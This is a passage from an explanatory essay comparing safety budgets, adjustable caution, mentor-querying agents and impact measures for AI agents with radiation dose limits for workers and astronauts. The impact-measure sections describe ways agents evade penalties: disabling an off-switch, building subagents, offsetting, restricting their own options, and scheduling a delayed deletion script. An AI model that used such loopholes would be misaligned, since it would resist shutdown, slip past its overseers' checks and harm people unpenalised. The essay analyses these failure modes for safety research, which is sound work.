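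Loosening limits after good behaviour can also lead to more harm. Overman and Bayati simulated an agent crossing a grid where wildlife is dense in summer and sparse in winter, and compared adjustable caution with fixed caution. During 70 steps in summer, the adjustable agent did 61 units of harm and the fixed one did 88. In winter, the adjustable agent became less cautious and did 55 units of harm, compared with 19 for the fixed one, though it also explored almost twice as many cells.

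Overman and Bayati consider this the right trade-off because there are fewer animals in each cell in winter. That defence is weak because the harm figures already reflect the number of animals. The agent did nearly three times as much harm as the fixed agent in the safer season because its target allowed some harm on 22.5% of steps. Over both seasons it did slightly more harm, 116 units compared with 107, but two short runs are too few to show which method is generally better.

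### Harm that cannot be averaged out

Under a target of 5%, one catastrophe after 10,000 clean steps counts as an excellent record. λ is at its lowest just before the catastrophe, because nothing has gone wrong for so long. The catastrophe raises λ by 0.095, but after nineteen more clean steps the agent takes as much risk as before. This is dangerous wherever catastrophes are rare and come without warning.

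Lowering the target α doesn't solve the problem. Even if the agent starts at λ_safe and K is 1, the guarantee allows total harm of αt + 1, which always leaves enough for one loss of the maximum size. With α at zero, λ never falls, so the agent gets no credit for good behaviour. If λ starts at 0, the agent can still do harm ten times before λ reaches 1. To rule out the first harm, λ would have to start at 1, and then the agent would only ever use the fallback. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommend combining it with checks on individual actions.

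Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, start from the total risk instead. If p is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at a step, given that none has happened yet, the chance of getting through all T steps is:

$$p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_T$$

In most learning theory, an agent's average shortfall per step only needs to approach zero as runs get longer. Suppose the risk of catastrophe at each step is 1/√T, where T is the number of steps in the run. The risk per step falls from 1% in a run of 10,000 steps to 0.1% in a run of a million, so the average improves, but a catastrophe is practically certain in both runs. Plaut, Zhu and Russell instead require the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run to approach that of a mentor, such as a human doctor supervising an AI doctor.

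An agent can't rely on trial and error, because an untried action might be excellent or disastrous. It may therefore ask a mentor what to do, but the share of steps on which it asks should shrink over time. Avoiding catastrophe under this condition is provably impossible in general. In the proof, the possible situations fall into many small groups, and an answer about one group reveals nothing about the others. An agent that rarely asks must guess in most groups, and the small risks from its wrong guesses add up to near-certain catastrophe, even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

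The result changes if the mentor's behaviour is regular enough for an agent to learn in ordinary conditions, where mistakes are not catastrophic. The agent mostly follows a standard learning method, but before it acts, it checks whether the mentor has recommended the same action in a similar enough situation. If not, it asks the mentor. This assumes that advice for one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, with the extra risk at most proportional to the difference between them. Both the gap in total risk and the share of steps that need help then approach zero.

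Agents may become independent slowly. If one number is enough to describe a situation, the proven upper limit on the agent's questions over a million steps is about 100,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. With ten numbers, it is about 720,000. The agent may need far fewer in practice, but for complicated work the proof alone doesn't guarantee much independence.

The agent's history affects what it may do alone only through the mentor's answers. The agent never observes how risky its actions were, and a long run without accidents gives it no extra freedom. After 10,000 steps in familiar situations, it still asks the mentor about the first unfamiliar one. Plaut and colleagues' design therefore prevents caution from fading during a quiet period, provided that the agent can recognise when a situation is new.

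*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, extends the result to agents that also have to earn reward. It also criticises a way of judging agents that overlooks past catastrophes. In its example, one action leads to "Heaven", where rewards are high forever, and the other to "Hell", where they are low forever. Some theories compare an agent only with what the best policy could do from the agent's present position, so an agent in Hell gets a perfect score because all its remaining actions are equally bad.

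This is a good objection to the scoring method, but it doesn't show that an agent's limits must depend on past harm. A forward-looking limit applied before the choice would include Hell among the possible outcomes. Once the agent is there, remembering how it arrived won't help it choose better. The record is useful to whoever decides whether to use the same learning method again.

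## Impact measures: whether an agent must answer for its earlier actions

Safety budgets and adjustable caution both require someone to specify in advance what counts as harm. An impact measure is meant to avoid this by scoring how much an agent has changed its surroundings. The designer subtracts the score from the agent's reward, so a robot told to carry a box across a room has a reason to go around a vase even if nobody mentioned vases. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggests that one measure might serve many tasks because different tasks can share side effects to avoid. For example, a painting robot and a cleaning robot have different goals, but neither should knock over the furniture.

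Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as:

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here r is the ordinary reward, s is the actual state of the world, and s′ is the baseline, the state against which the designer measures the agent's effects. The function d measures the difference between the two states, and β sets how heavily that difference counts. The agent weighs the penalty against the reward, so no total amount of damage forces it to stop, and a large enough reward outweighs any damage. Krakovna and colleagues chose this trade-off deliberately, because a strict ban on irreversible changes would stop a robot from breaking eggs to make an omelette, however much somebody wanted one.

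### Three baselines

Designers have mainly used three baselines:

- The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted.
- The stepwise inaction baseline, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced, is the world as it would be now if the agent had done everything it did except its last action.

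Suppose a robot breaks a vase at step 5 of a 20-step task, and a difference of one vase from the comparison world carries a 2-point penalty. Under the starting-state and inaction baselines, the vase is still whole in the comparison world, so the robot loses 2 points at every step from 5 to 20, or 32 points in all. Under the stepwise baseline, it loses 2 points only at step 5, because from step 6 on the comparison world also contains the broken vase.

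Continuing to penalize the robot for the broken vase doesn't necessarily make the robot more careful. If nobody can mend the vase, the robot loses 2 points a step whatever it does, so the penalty can't influence its choices. The penalty affects its behaviour only if the robot can still undo the damage, and it stops once the robot does so. Under a safety budget, by contrast, even permanent damage restricts later actions because it uses up allowance, and repairing damage doesn't restore that allowance. None of the three baselines gives the agent extra allowance for later steps when it avoids a penalty.

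### Relative reachability and attainable utility

The simplest way to measure d is to ask how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as:

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y under policy π, and γᵣ is a discount factor. If the agent cannot reach y from x, R is 0. A penalty of 1 − R(s; s′) is therefore at its maximum of 1 after any irreversible change, whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred. Under the starting-state or inaction baseline, an agent that has broken one vase could break the other ninety-nine without increasing its penalty.

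Relative reachability, their alternative, counts how many states the agent has made harder to reach:

$$d_{RR} = \frac{\ell_1 + \ell_2 + \dots + \ell_n}{n}, \qquad \ell_i = \max\left\{0,\; R(s'; x_i) - R(s; x_i)\right\}$$

Here x₁ to xₙ are all the possible states, and each ℓ measures how much harder one of them is to reach from the actual state s than from the baseline s′. The penalty applies only to irreversible changes when γᵣ is 1, and also to changes that would take time to reverse when γᵣ is below 1.

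Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a room with two vases, which has four possible states. While both vases are whole, the agent can reach all four. After it breaks one, it can reach two, so the penalty is 1/2. After it breaks both, it can reach only one, and the penalty rises to 3/4. The second vase therefore adds only 1/4. With ten vases, breaking the first would still add 1/2, and breaking the last would add less than 0.001. These amounts are the same under all three baselines, so in this example earlier damage reduces the penalty for further damage, the reverse of a safety budget. Weighting states by how much people care about them, which Krakovna and colleagues suggest for other reasons, could change these amounts.

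Turner and colleagues measure impact by what the agent could still achieve. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals and calculates:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

Q with index i is the most reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal i after taking action a, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. The agent's reward becomes

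$$R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

This formula does not treat irreversible changes differently from reversible ones. It penalizes breaking a vase only as far as this changes how well the agent could achieve the auxiliary goals, so there is no penalty if none of those goals depends on the vase. Even so, Turner and colleagues found that randomly generated goals worked in their tests, and that five were enough. They kept λ fixed, whereas Overman and Bayati raise it after harm, so earlier harm increases the penalty for a given impact even though each comparison covers a single action.

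The attainable utility measure penalizes gains in an agent's ability to pursue goals as well as losses. If it penalized only losses, an agent about to be turned off could disable its off-switch without penalty, because doing so would preserve its ability to pursue every goal.

### What the baselines did in gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baselines and measures in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. In the first, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a diner, and the agent has to reach a goal without touching the food. In the second, a vase on the belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. In the third, a box blocks the agent's way. The agent can push it into a corner, where it stays permanently, or take a slightly longer route and push it aside.

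They trained a simple learning agent for 10,000 episodes in each case and repeated this 20 times. For relative reachability and attainable utility, the results were:

| Desired behaviour | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the sushi for the diner | No | Yes | Yes |
| Leaves the rescued vase off the belt | Yes | Not in four of six versions | Yes |
| Keeps the box out of the corner | Yes | Yes | Yes |

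The starting-state agents took the sushi because the diner eating it would be irreversible, and this baseline doesn't distinguish the diner's effects from the agent's. Agents with the simple penalty of 1 − R left the sushi alone only because they couldn't return to the starting state whatever they did, so their penalty was always at its maximum.

Agents with the inaction baseline usually put the vase back on the belt. Suppose the vase would break at step 4 if left alone, and the agent takes it off at step 2. From step 4 to step 20, an intact vase is a departure from the baseline, and the agent loses 2 points a step. Leaving the vase safe therefore earns 50 − 34 = 16 points. If the agent puts it back and it breaks at step 6, the agent is penalized for only two steps and earns 46. Undoing one's own effects to escape a penalty is called offsetting. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent loses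 2 points for the rescue and would lose another 2 for putting the vase back, so it leaves the vase where it is. One version of relative reachability avoided offsetting even under the inaction baseline. It penalized only irreversible losses, and the agent could always put the vase back on the belt, so keeping the vase safe incurred no penalty.

Without any penalty, the agent scored 0.98 out of 1 on the vase task. With the standard version of relative reachability and the inaction baseline, it scored 0, so the safety measure itself caused the breakage. Krakovna and colleagues had chosen β separately for each test, using a score of correct behaviour that the agent never saw. This makes the successes less impressive. It also makes the failures more significant, since none of the eight settings they tried prevented them.

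Turner and colleagues found a similar pattern in five tests of their own. A starting-state agent stopped a pallet that was already on its way to somebody, and an inaction agent rescued a vase and then put it back. The only agent that passed all five tests combined attainable utility with the stepwise baseline, a penalty on gains as well as losses, and several steps of planning. This helps explain why the stepwise baseline became popular. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses it, because it penalizes each action only once and never penalizes doing nothing. But in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans concluded that impact measures as a whole still had important unsolved problems.

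### Harm that is already on its way

If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it hits the ground, the fall is part of the stepwise baseline, so the agent receives no penalty for the breakage.

The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, a prediction of what would happen if the agent did nothing from now on. The designer makes one prediction from the actual state and another from the baseline state, and compares them. In the version used by Krakovna and colleagues, V is the value of a state, such as how easily the agent can reach some other state from it, and the comparison uses

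$$RV(s_t) = (1-\gamma)\left[V(s_t) + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) + \gamma^2 V(s_{t+2}) + \dots\right]$$

where the later states are the ones that follow if the agent does nothing. The dropped vase breaks in one prediction and not in the other, so the agent pays when it lets go.

Looking further ahead can greatly increase the penalty. In an example from Turner and colleagues, the agent will be shut off for good unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and its only auxiliary goal is to stay on. With their discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch at once is worth 250 under that goal. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The one-step penalty for disabling the switch is therefore 1. If the comparison is instead with a rollout in which the agent keeps doing nothing and is shut off, the penalty is 250.

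Rollouts still fail when a task requires the agent to start something dangerous and then stop it. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to go to the shop. It opens the front door, and if it doesn't close it, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout predicts this, so the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. Once the agent is outside, however, the default outcome is that the door stays open and the vase breaks. The agent has already received the penalty and closing the door wouldn't reduce it, so it has no incentive to do so.

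A self-driving car can make the same mistake with worse consequences. The car accelerates from rest towards a crossing where the light is red and a pedestrian is in the road. If it does nothing more, it will keep rolling and hit the pedestrian. Suppose the trip is worth 10 points, waiting at the light costs 1, and the penalty for hitting the pedestrian is 6. Leave aside the other effects of driving, and let the measure penalize only losses:

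| Plan | Stepwise baseline with rollouts | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Stay parked | 0 | 0 |
| Drive through the red light | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| Drive and stop at the light | 10 − 6 − 1 = 3 | 10 − 1 = 9 |

The stepwise baseline penalizes the car for the collision when it accelerates, before anyone knows whether it will brake. Braking doesn't remove that penalty, so the car drives on. If the measure also penalized gains, as attainable utility does, braking would add another 6 points for changing the pedestrian's expected fate. No penalty of any size makes the car set off and then stop. Raising it to 20, for example, would keep the car parked.

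Impact measures don't penalize an agent for whatever would happen if it did nothing. Without some exemption of this kind, agents would interfere with ordinary events, for example by taking sushi away from diners. But when a car has already accelerated towards a crossing, the exemption also covers harm caused by its own momentum. A rule can avoid this fault without looking back, since a car penalized simply for hitting people would brake at the crossing with no record of having accelerated. To separate a danger the agent created from one it merely found, however, a designer needs some information about the past. This is a reason to look back even when nobody has promised to keep total harm below some limit.

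### Going back to the inaction baseline

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues recommend measuring impact against a world in which the agent has done nothing from the start. The vase in the hall is unbroken in that world, so the agent closes the door to protect it. The same baseline gives the car a reason to brake.

This brings back offsetting, but they argue that offsetting isn't always bad. The agent should close a door to undo the effects of opening it, but putting a rescued vase back on the belt undoes the task itself. They propose using the task reward to make this distinction, by rewarding the agent for every step on which the vase is safe instead of once for the rescue. In the earlier example, a reward of 3 points a step from step 2 onwards would give the agent 57 − 34 = 23 points for leaving the vase safe and only 12 − 4 = 8 for putting it back. The reward has to be larger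 than the penalty, though, because at 1 point a step the agent would do better to let the vase break.

If the designer can't change the reward function, another fix is to restart the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a reward. After the rescue, the new baseline has the vase off the belt, so there is nothing to offset. Opening the door earns no reward, so its effects still count against the agent until it reaches the shop. But this fix depends on when rewards arrive. If the car earned a point for passing a checkpoint just before the crossing, the new baseline would contain a moving car, and the car would again have no reason to brake.

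The 2020 experiments tested a related idea. The agent earned extra reward for remaining able to carry out possible future tasks, but only those that would also have been possible if it had done nothing. If the agent needs n steps to complete a future task, and an agent that had done nothing would need n′, the task contributes

$$\gamma^{\max(n,\,n')}$$

The agent therefore earns nothing by gaining an advantage over the idle agent, so it has no reason to take the sushi. With exact calculation, which was possible only in the smaller tests, it left the sushi alone and caused no side effects. A neural-network approximation was less reliable. In the hardest puzzle, which had three boxes, it averaged 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent without the extra reward. None of these tests compared the inaction baseline with the stepwise one, so the argument for switching depends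 on the door example and others like it.

The inaction baseline also requires the agent to know what would have happened if it had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a person walking into a room and knocking over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should leave the person alone in those cases and avoid breaking the vase itself in the other 90%. It therefore has to know which case it is in, and an average over both isn't enough. In a simulator, the designer can replay the same random events without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to do this outside a simulator.

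Doing nothing may not be a sensible standard. A driver who does nothing on a winding road will crash and spill any coffee in the car, so under the stepwise baseline an agent driving the car can spill the coffee without penalty. Following the road would be a better default, but somebody would have to specify a suitable default for every kind of task. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a possible substitute, an agent that always hands the decision to a human, which Kosoy proposed in 2021 as a standard for judging performance.

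### Paying to have fewer options

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argues that agents can also reduce their penalties by restricting themselves. He attributes this problem to two baselines in the title of his post, *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*, and to the stepwise baseline in its opening, but his argument applies to all three.

A robot earns a reward for reaching a blue button eight squares away. Its one auxiliary goal is to press a red button, which it doesn't intend to do. The red button is seven steps away at the start, and the direct route to the blue button passes within three steps of it. Attainable utility penalizes the robot both for moving closer to the red button, which makes it easier to press, and for moving away, which makes it harder. If pressing the red button is worth 1 point, the penalty under the stepwise baseline is 2(γ³ −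 γ⁷) for the direct route and 2(γ⁷ − γ³⁰) for a detour of 46 steps.

Armstrong then lets the robot block its own ability to move south, towards the red button, for n turns. This costs γ⁷ − γⁿ⁺³ once, because the robot would have to wait before it could press the button. It can then take the direct route without any further penalty:

| Plan | Penalty if γ = 0.9 | Penalty if γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
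| Direct route | 0.501 | 0.076 |
| Detour | 0.872 | 0.385 |
| Block for 31 turns, then direct route | 0.450 | 0.222 |
| Block for 12 turns, then direct route | 0.272 | 0.072 |

Armstrong says that his block of more than 30 turns beats both routes, but this is true only if γ is about 0.9 or lower. His conclusion still holds, because a block of 12 turns is long enough for the walk and beats the direct route for any γ below 1. Under the other two baselines, the robot is penalized whenever the red button is easier or harder to press than it was at the start, and it would again give up some reward to keep the button from becoming easier to reach.

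This is a failure of time consistency, since the robot accepts a loss to limit its own later choices, though it gives up only a move it was never going to make. Changing the baseline doesn't help, because the problem comes from measuring what the agent could do. If the measure covered only facts about the world, such as whether a vase was whole, the robot would gain nothing by blocking itself. One commenter on the post replied that such trades can be welcome if the agent gives up general power for a narrow ability. In Armstrong's example, though, the block expires after a few turns, and the robot keeps whatever it has gained.

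### Subagents

An agent can restrict itself more thoroughly by building a second agent and leaving the work to it. Armstrong explains in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* that, under a stepwise baseline without rollouts, the first agent then only has to do nothing. The actual world and the comparison world are identical from that point on, so the penalty is zero whatever the second agent does.

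Building the subagent might incur a penalty, but *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* shows how an agent can avoid it. In Armstrong's gridworld, the first robot assembles a second one and programs it to stand still for two turns and then act freely. The first robot can still reach the red button as quickly as before, so its attainable utility doesn't change.

Inaction rollouts close this particular gap, because they predict what the subagent will do while its maker is idle. In effect they turn the stepwise baseline into an inaction baseline that starts when the agent builds the subagent. Whether the penalty still works then depends on what it measures:

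| What the penalty measures | Stepwise baseline, no rollouts | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the world | Subagent avoids it | Still works |
| Power the agent has lost | Subagent avoids it | Still works |
| Power the agent has gained | Subagent avoids it | Subagent mostly avoids it |

The last row shows a problem with attainable utility, which is meant to stop agents from becoming too powerful. The formula counts only what the first robot could do, so its subagent can walk past the red button without penalty, as long as it doesn't press the button and wouldn't obey an order to press it. This turns a rule against gaining the power to do something into a weaker rule against doing it. Armstrong thinks relative reachability is less vulnerable, because it penalizes an agent for losing options, and using a subagent doesn't avoid that penalty.

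Krakovna replied that a stepwise baseline without rollouts misses every delayed effect, with or without subagents. She also pointed out that the auxiliary goal in Armstrong's example rewards only the first robot for pressing the red button. A designer could choose goals that a subagent would affect, such as reaching any state other than the one before the subagent was created. The rollout would then register a difference without the designer having to define a subagent.

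Armstrong answered that the penalty for building a subagent has to be larger than the penalty for doing the job directly. A subagent that can control its effects precisely may be the way to get anything useful done with the smallest penalty. Krakovna agreed that this comparison matters and explained why using a subagent might incur the smaller penalty. On a winding road, rollouts can penalize the driver repeatedly for turning the wheel, because each turn prevents a predicted crash. An agent that hands the wheel to a subagent and sits still avoids those repeated penalties. She regards this as a general fault in rollouts that still needs fixing.

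The database agent could do something similar without building a robot by starting a script that waits an hour and then deletes old records, and doing nothing while the script runs. Under a stepwise baseline without rollouts, the deletions would incur no penalty. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) offers a more practical definition of a side effect for software agents. An action has a side effect if, compared with doing nothing, it changes a listed part of the outside world, such as a database or a financial ledger, and the agent can't freely and immediately reverse the change. This definition compares only the next state of the listed parts, so launching the script would count as a side effect only if the list also included scheduled jobs.

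## Radiation limits for workers and astronauts

Employers of radiation workers have kept running totals of each person's dose since the 1950s. The doses workers normally receive cause no immediate injury, but they slightly raise the chance of cancer years later, and doctors can seldom tell whether a particular cancer came from the job. Dose limits therefore restrict the risk a worker takes on, and the worker's remaining allowance is the same whether or not they fall ill.

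US rules give radiation doses in rem, while most other countries use millisieverts (mSv). Both units weight radiation by the harm it does to the body, and 1 rem is 10 mSv. In *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses an estimate of five extra fatal cancers per 10,000 people for each rem. The estimate assumes that risk rises in proportion to dose, so 5 rem would add 0.25 percentage points to a person's lifetime risk of dying from cancer, which is about 20% without that dose.

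### Five rem for every year over 18

From the late 1950s, US rules and international advice tied a worker's total dose to age. If D is the total dose in rem and N is the worker's age at the last birthday, the limit was:

$$D \le 5\,(N - 18)$$

A US employer who used this formula had to know the worker's dose history and keep the worker's dose to no more than 3 rem in any quarter.

A worker who has just turned 30 and has received 20 rem has 40 rem unused, because the formula permits 5 × 12 = 60 rem at that age. The quarterly cap limits her to 12 rem a year, and her total allowance rises by 5 rem each birthday. She can receive 12 rem a year for five years, which brings her to 80 rem, the limit for a worker of 34. After that, she can receive up to 5 rem a year. A colleague of the same age who has already received 60 rem can receive no more until his next birthday, even if the two do the same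 job and each rem is equally dangerous to both.

The formula also gave people credit for low exposure that had required no restraint. Someone who worked in a bakery until 40 and then took a job at a nuclear plant started with 110 unused rem. With the 5 rem added each year, that was enough for fifteen years at 12 rem a year.

In 1975 the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements (NCRP), a US advisory body, published a table with separate annual dose limits for planning exposure and for reviewing it afterward. As reproduced in OSHA's *Maximum Permissible Dose Equivalent for Occupational Exposure*, the limits were 5 rem for planning a year's exposure and 10 to 15 rem for reviewing a past year. The table also used the age formula to limit the long-term total.

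### An annual limit without carry-over

In 1977 the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) recommended a flat limit of 5 rem a year, and the NRC adopted most of its advice in 1991. According to the NRC, the older limits were based on implicit judgements about health, and the new one on an estimate of risk. The aim was for radiation workers to be about as likely to die of cancer caused by their work as other workers were to die from the hazards of theirs. A rule that allowed someone 12 rem in a year because their earlier doses had been low did not fit this aim well. The age formula also became largely redundant, since a worker who starts at 18 and never receives more than 5 rem in a year can accumulate at most about the same total as the formula allowed.

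Under the 1991 rule, the 30-year-old worker may receive 5 rem this year instead of 12, and she loses her 40 unused rem. Her colleague who has already received 60 rem may also receive 5. Earlier years no longer affect the ordinary limit, but the current year still works like a safety budget. Changing jobs doesn't reset it, because a new employer must deduct the dose the worker received elsewhere that year.

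Employers therefore need records from one another, and some go missing. Under the earlier rule, an employer had to assume that a worker received the full limit in any period without data. Critics objected that these fictitious doses would mislead researchers. Overstated doses make radiation look safer than it is. The NRC responded in the Federal Register (1991) by telling employers to leave the gap blank but subtract 1.25 rem from the current year's limit for each missing quarter. A worker who arrives on 1 July without records may receive up to 2.5 rem until the records are found.

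The NRC also kept cumulative records after it dropped the cumulative limit. Several employers saw no point in this, but federal guidance recommended giving workers the information.

Cumulative limits remain for planned special exposures. Under the current rules, in eCFR's *Occupational dose limits for adults*, an employer may authorise one only in an exceptional situation, when other ways of avoiding the dose are unavailable or impractical. A worker may receive up to 5 rem this way in a year, on top of the ordinary 5, and up to 25 rem in a lifetime. Any past dose above a limit is subtracted from the 25, but years of low dose add nothing to it. In an example from the NRC's *Health Physics Questions and Answers*, a worker once exceeded the external limit by 4 rem and also inhaled too much radioactive material, which counts as another 0.24 rem. That leaves 20.8 rem for special exposures.

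The NRC has received no reports of planned special exposures since it created them in 1991. It thinks the paperwork and the "exceptional" label probably put employers off.

### After a worker exceeds the limit

A worker who has reached 5 rem may receive no more that year, except in a planned special exposure. The NRC's *Health Physics Questions and Answers* also notes that the agency's 1991 rule removed an allowance of 1 rem a quarter for people who had exceeded the limit.

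If an accident in March gives a worker 8 rem, his ordinary work with radiation stops until January. The 3 rem above the limit count against his allowance for special exposures, leaving him at most 2 rem for the rest of the year and 22 rem for the rest of his life. In January his ordinary allowance returns to the full 5 rem, but the lifetime reduction remains. Most of the penalty therefore ends with the calendar year, and the same accident in December would stop his ordinary work for only a few weeks.

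Pregnant workers get different treatment. Once a worker has declared her pregnancy, her employer has to keep the dose to the embryo or fetus within 0.5 rem over the whole pregnancy. But she may already have used most of that before the declaration. If d is the dose by then, the further allowance works out as:

$$\max\{\,0.5 - d,\; 0.05\,\}$$

If the worker has already received 0.3 rem, she may receive another 0.2 rem before reaching the 0.5 rem limit. If she has received 0.48 rem, she may receive another 0.05 rem, although only 0.02 rem remains under the limit. If she has received 0.6 rem, she is already over the limit but may still receive another 0.05 rem. Her employer then counts as complying with the limit, even though her total may reach 0.65 rem.

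Someone asked the NRC to give other workers who reached 5 rem a small further allowance, like the one for pregnant workers, arguing that so small a dose is not biologically significant. The NRC refused. That is hard to defend on biological grounds alone, since a small dose is no more dangerous to an adult who has already reached the limit. The better explanation is probably practical. A woman can use up the fetal limit before she knows she is pregnant, and US rules let her choose whether to declare the pregnancy. If she were allowed no further dose for the rest of the pregnancy, she could lose the work by declaring, which would give her a reason to delay.

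### Averages over five years

Under an annual limit of 5 rem, a worker could still accumulate 250 rem over fifty years. The ICRP and the NCRP aim for a lifetime total of around 100 rem, or 1,000 mSv, according to the National Academies' *Space Radiation and Astronaut Health* (2021). Since 1990 the ICRP has therefore recommended an average of 20 mSv a year over defined five-year periods, with no more than 50 mSv in any single year. The NCRP now recommends at most 50 mSv a year and a lifetime total of 10 mSv for each year of age. That limits a 30-year-old worker to a total of 300 mSv (30 rem), half of what the old formula allowed.

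Averaging doses over five years brings back some carry-over, because a low dose in one year allows a higher dose in a later one. If the five-year periods are fixed, a worker could receive 50 mSv in each of the last two years of one period and the first two years of the next, for a total of 200 mSv in four years. If the five-year window moved forward every year, she could receive at most 100 mSv in any five years.

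The NRC wants to reintroduce carry-over in the United States, with a moving window but a much larger total. Under its proposal, the ordinary limit stays at 5 rem a year. An employer could raise it for a particular worker through a "planned occupational dose limit extension". If D₄ is the worker's total dose over the preceding four years, the most that she could receive in the current year, in rem, would be:

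$$\min\{\,10,\; 25 - D_4\,\}$$

A worker who has averaged 3 rem a year has 13 rem left in the window and could receive the maximum of 10. One who has averaged 4.5 rem could receive 7, and one who has received 5 rem every year could not get an extension. Nearly all workers would qualify for the full 10 rem because, as the NRC observes, they rarely come close to even small fractions of the limits.

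The employer would have to authorise the extension in writing before the worker passed the ordinary limit, so nobody could use an extension to excuse an accident afterwards. Minors and women who have declared a pregnancy could not take part, and the limit for the lens of the eye would not change.

Under the wording of the proposed section, a worker can exceed the 25-rem five-year total without any employer breaking a condition, because an employer has to check the total only when authorising an extension. Suppose a worker with no earlier dose receives 10 rem in each of two years under extensions, and then 5 rem in each of the next three under the ordinary limit. Both extensions are permissible because the total is 20 rem at the time of the second. The last three years need no extension, and under the proposal, doses from extensions don't count when an employer applies the ordinary limit in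 later years. The worker therefore receives 35 rem in five years.

The allowance also doesn't depend on age or on how long someone has worked with radiation. The NRC calculates it as five years at 5 rem, minus what the worker has received, so a newcomer begins with all 25 rem, much as the baker began with 110. A person who started at 18 could reach 25 rem by 21. The old age-based formula, which the NRC dropped partly because it allowed too high a dose in a single year, would have permitted 15 rem by that age.

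The NRC defends the carry-over by arguing that each annual limit is one year's share of a lifetime limit, so a worker who received less than 5 rem in a year took a smaller risk than regulators had accepted and can safely use some of the difference later. The agency also complains that employers sometimes spend time and money during maintenance adding shielding or bringing in extra people to keep each worker under 5 rem. If risk is proportional to dose, splitting 10 rem between two people does not reduce the expected number of cancers, though shielding does.

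This reasoning works if the limit of 5 rem a year was meant to set an acceptable total dose over many years, but the annual limit was never the only protection. Employers also had to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), and the NRC mainly credits ALARA practices for today's low doses. The same proposal would remove ALARA, so workers with low past doses could be exposed to more radiation while their employers no longer had to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable.

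In place of ALARA, the NRC would require stricter precautions as doses approach the limit. Under its planned guidance, an employer could decline a protective measure that costs more than about $5,200 for each rem it spares a person. That test is forward-looking, because the threshold is the same for a worker's first rem of the year as for her fifth. *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the Union of Concerned Scientists sees no technical or practical basis for the change to ALARA.

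The proposal would also loosen one reporting requirement. If a worker received 7 rem in a year without authorisation, the employer would have to report it under that provision only if the worker's five-year total exceeded 25 rem. That makes sense for a risk budget, since the worker still has room in the total. But an unplanned 7 rem is also evidence that the employer has lost track of its workers' doses, and the regulator would no longer get that evidence.

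None of this is law yet. The NRC published the proposal on 15 July 2026, and more than 550 people attended its public meeting in August. ASNT's *NRC Moves to Replace ALARA in Radiation Protection Overhaul* quotes an NPR report that the NRC told attendees it expected employers to use extensions sparingly, for work such as refuelling reactors. Nieh (2026), the NRC's chairman, turned down a senator's request for more time, and comments closed on 31 August. In September, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) listed 17 February 2027 as the expected date of the final rule. The NRC had not issued one by early December.

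Take the worker of 30 again, and suppose that 8 of her 20 rem came in the past four years and none this year. The rules would allow her very different doses:

| Rule | Most she may receive this year | Effect of earlier doses |
|---|---|---|
| Age formula with quarterly cap | 12 rem | Unused dose carries over for life |
| US annual limit since 1991 | 5 rem | None |
| The same, with a planned special exposure | 10 rem | Only special exposures and overexposures count |
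| ICRP average, if all five years fall in one period | 2 rem | The 8 rem use up most of the 10 |
| NCRP's current advice | 5 rem | 10 rem remain of her total at this age |
| NRC proposal of 2026, with an extension | 10 rem | 17 rem remain in the window |

The ICRP's limit and the NRC's proposal both apply to a worker's total dose over five years, but one allows five times as much as the other. The size of the allowed total matters more here than the decision to track a total.

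### NASA's career limit

Astronauts receive far more radiation than most workers on the ground, and NASA limits their total exposure over a career. Until 2022, NASA had to be 95% confident that an astronaut's planned exposure carried no more than a 3% risk of death from radiation-induced cancer. To be that confident, it aimed for a central estimate of about 1%.

The permitted dose varied with age and sex because risk does. It ranged from about 180 mSv for a 30-year-old woman to about 700 mSv for a 60-year-old man, according to the National Academies. Women had lower limits mainly because their risks of some cancers, including breast and lung cancer, are higher in NASA's model.

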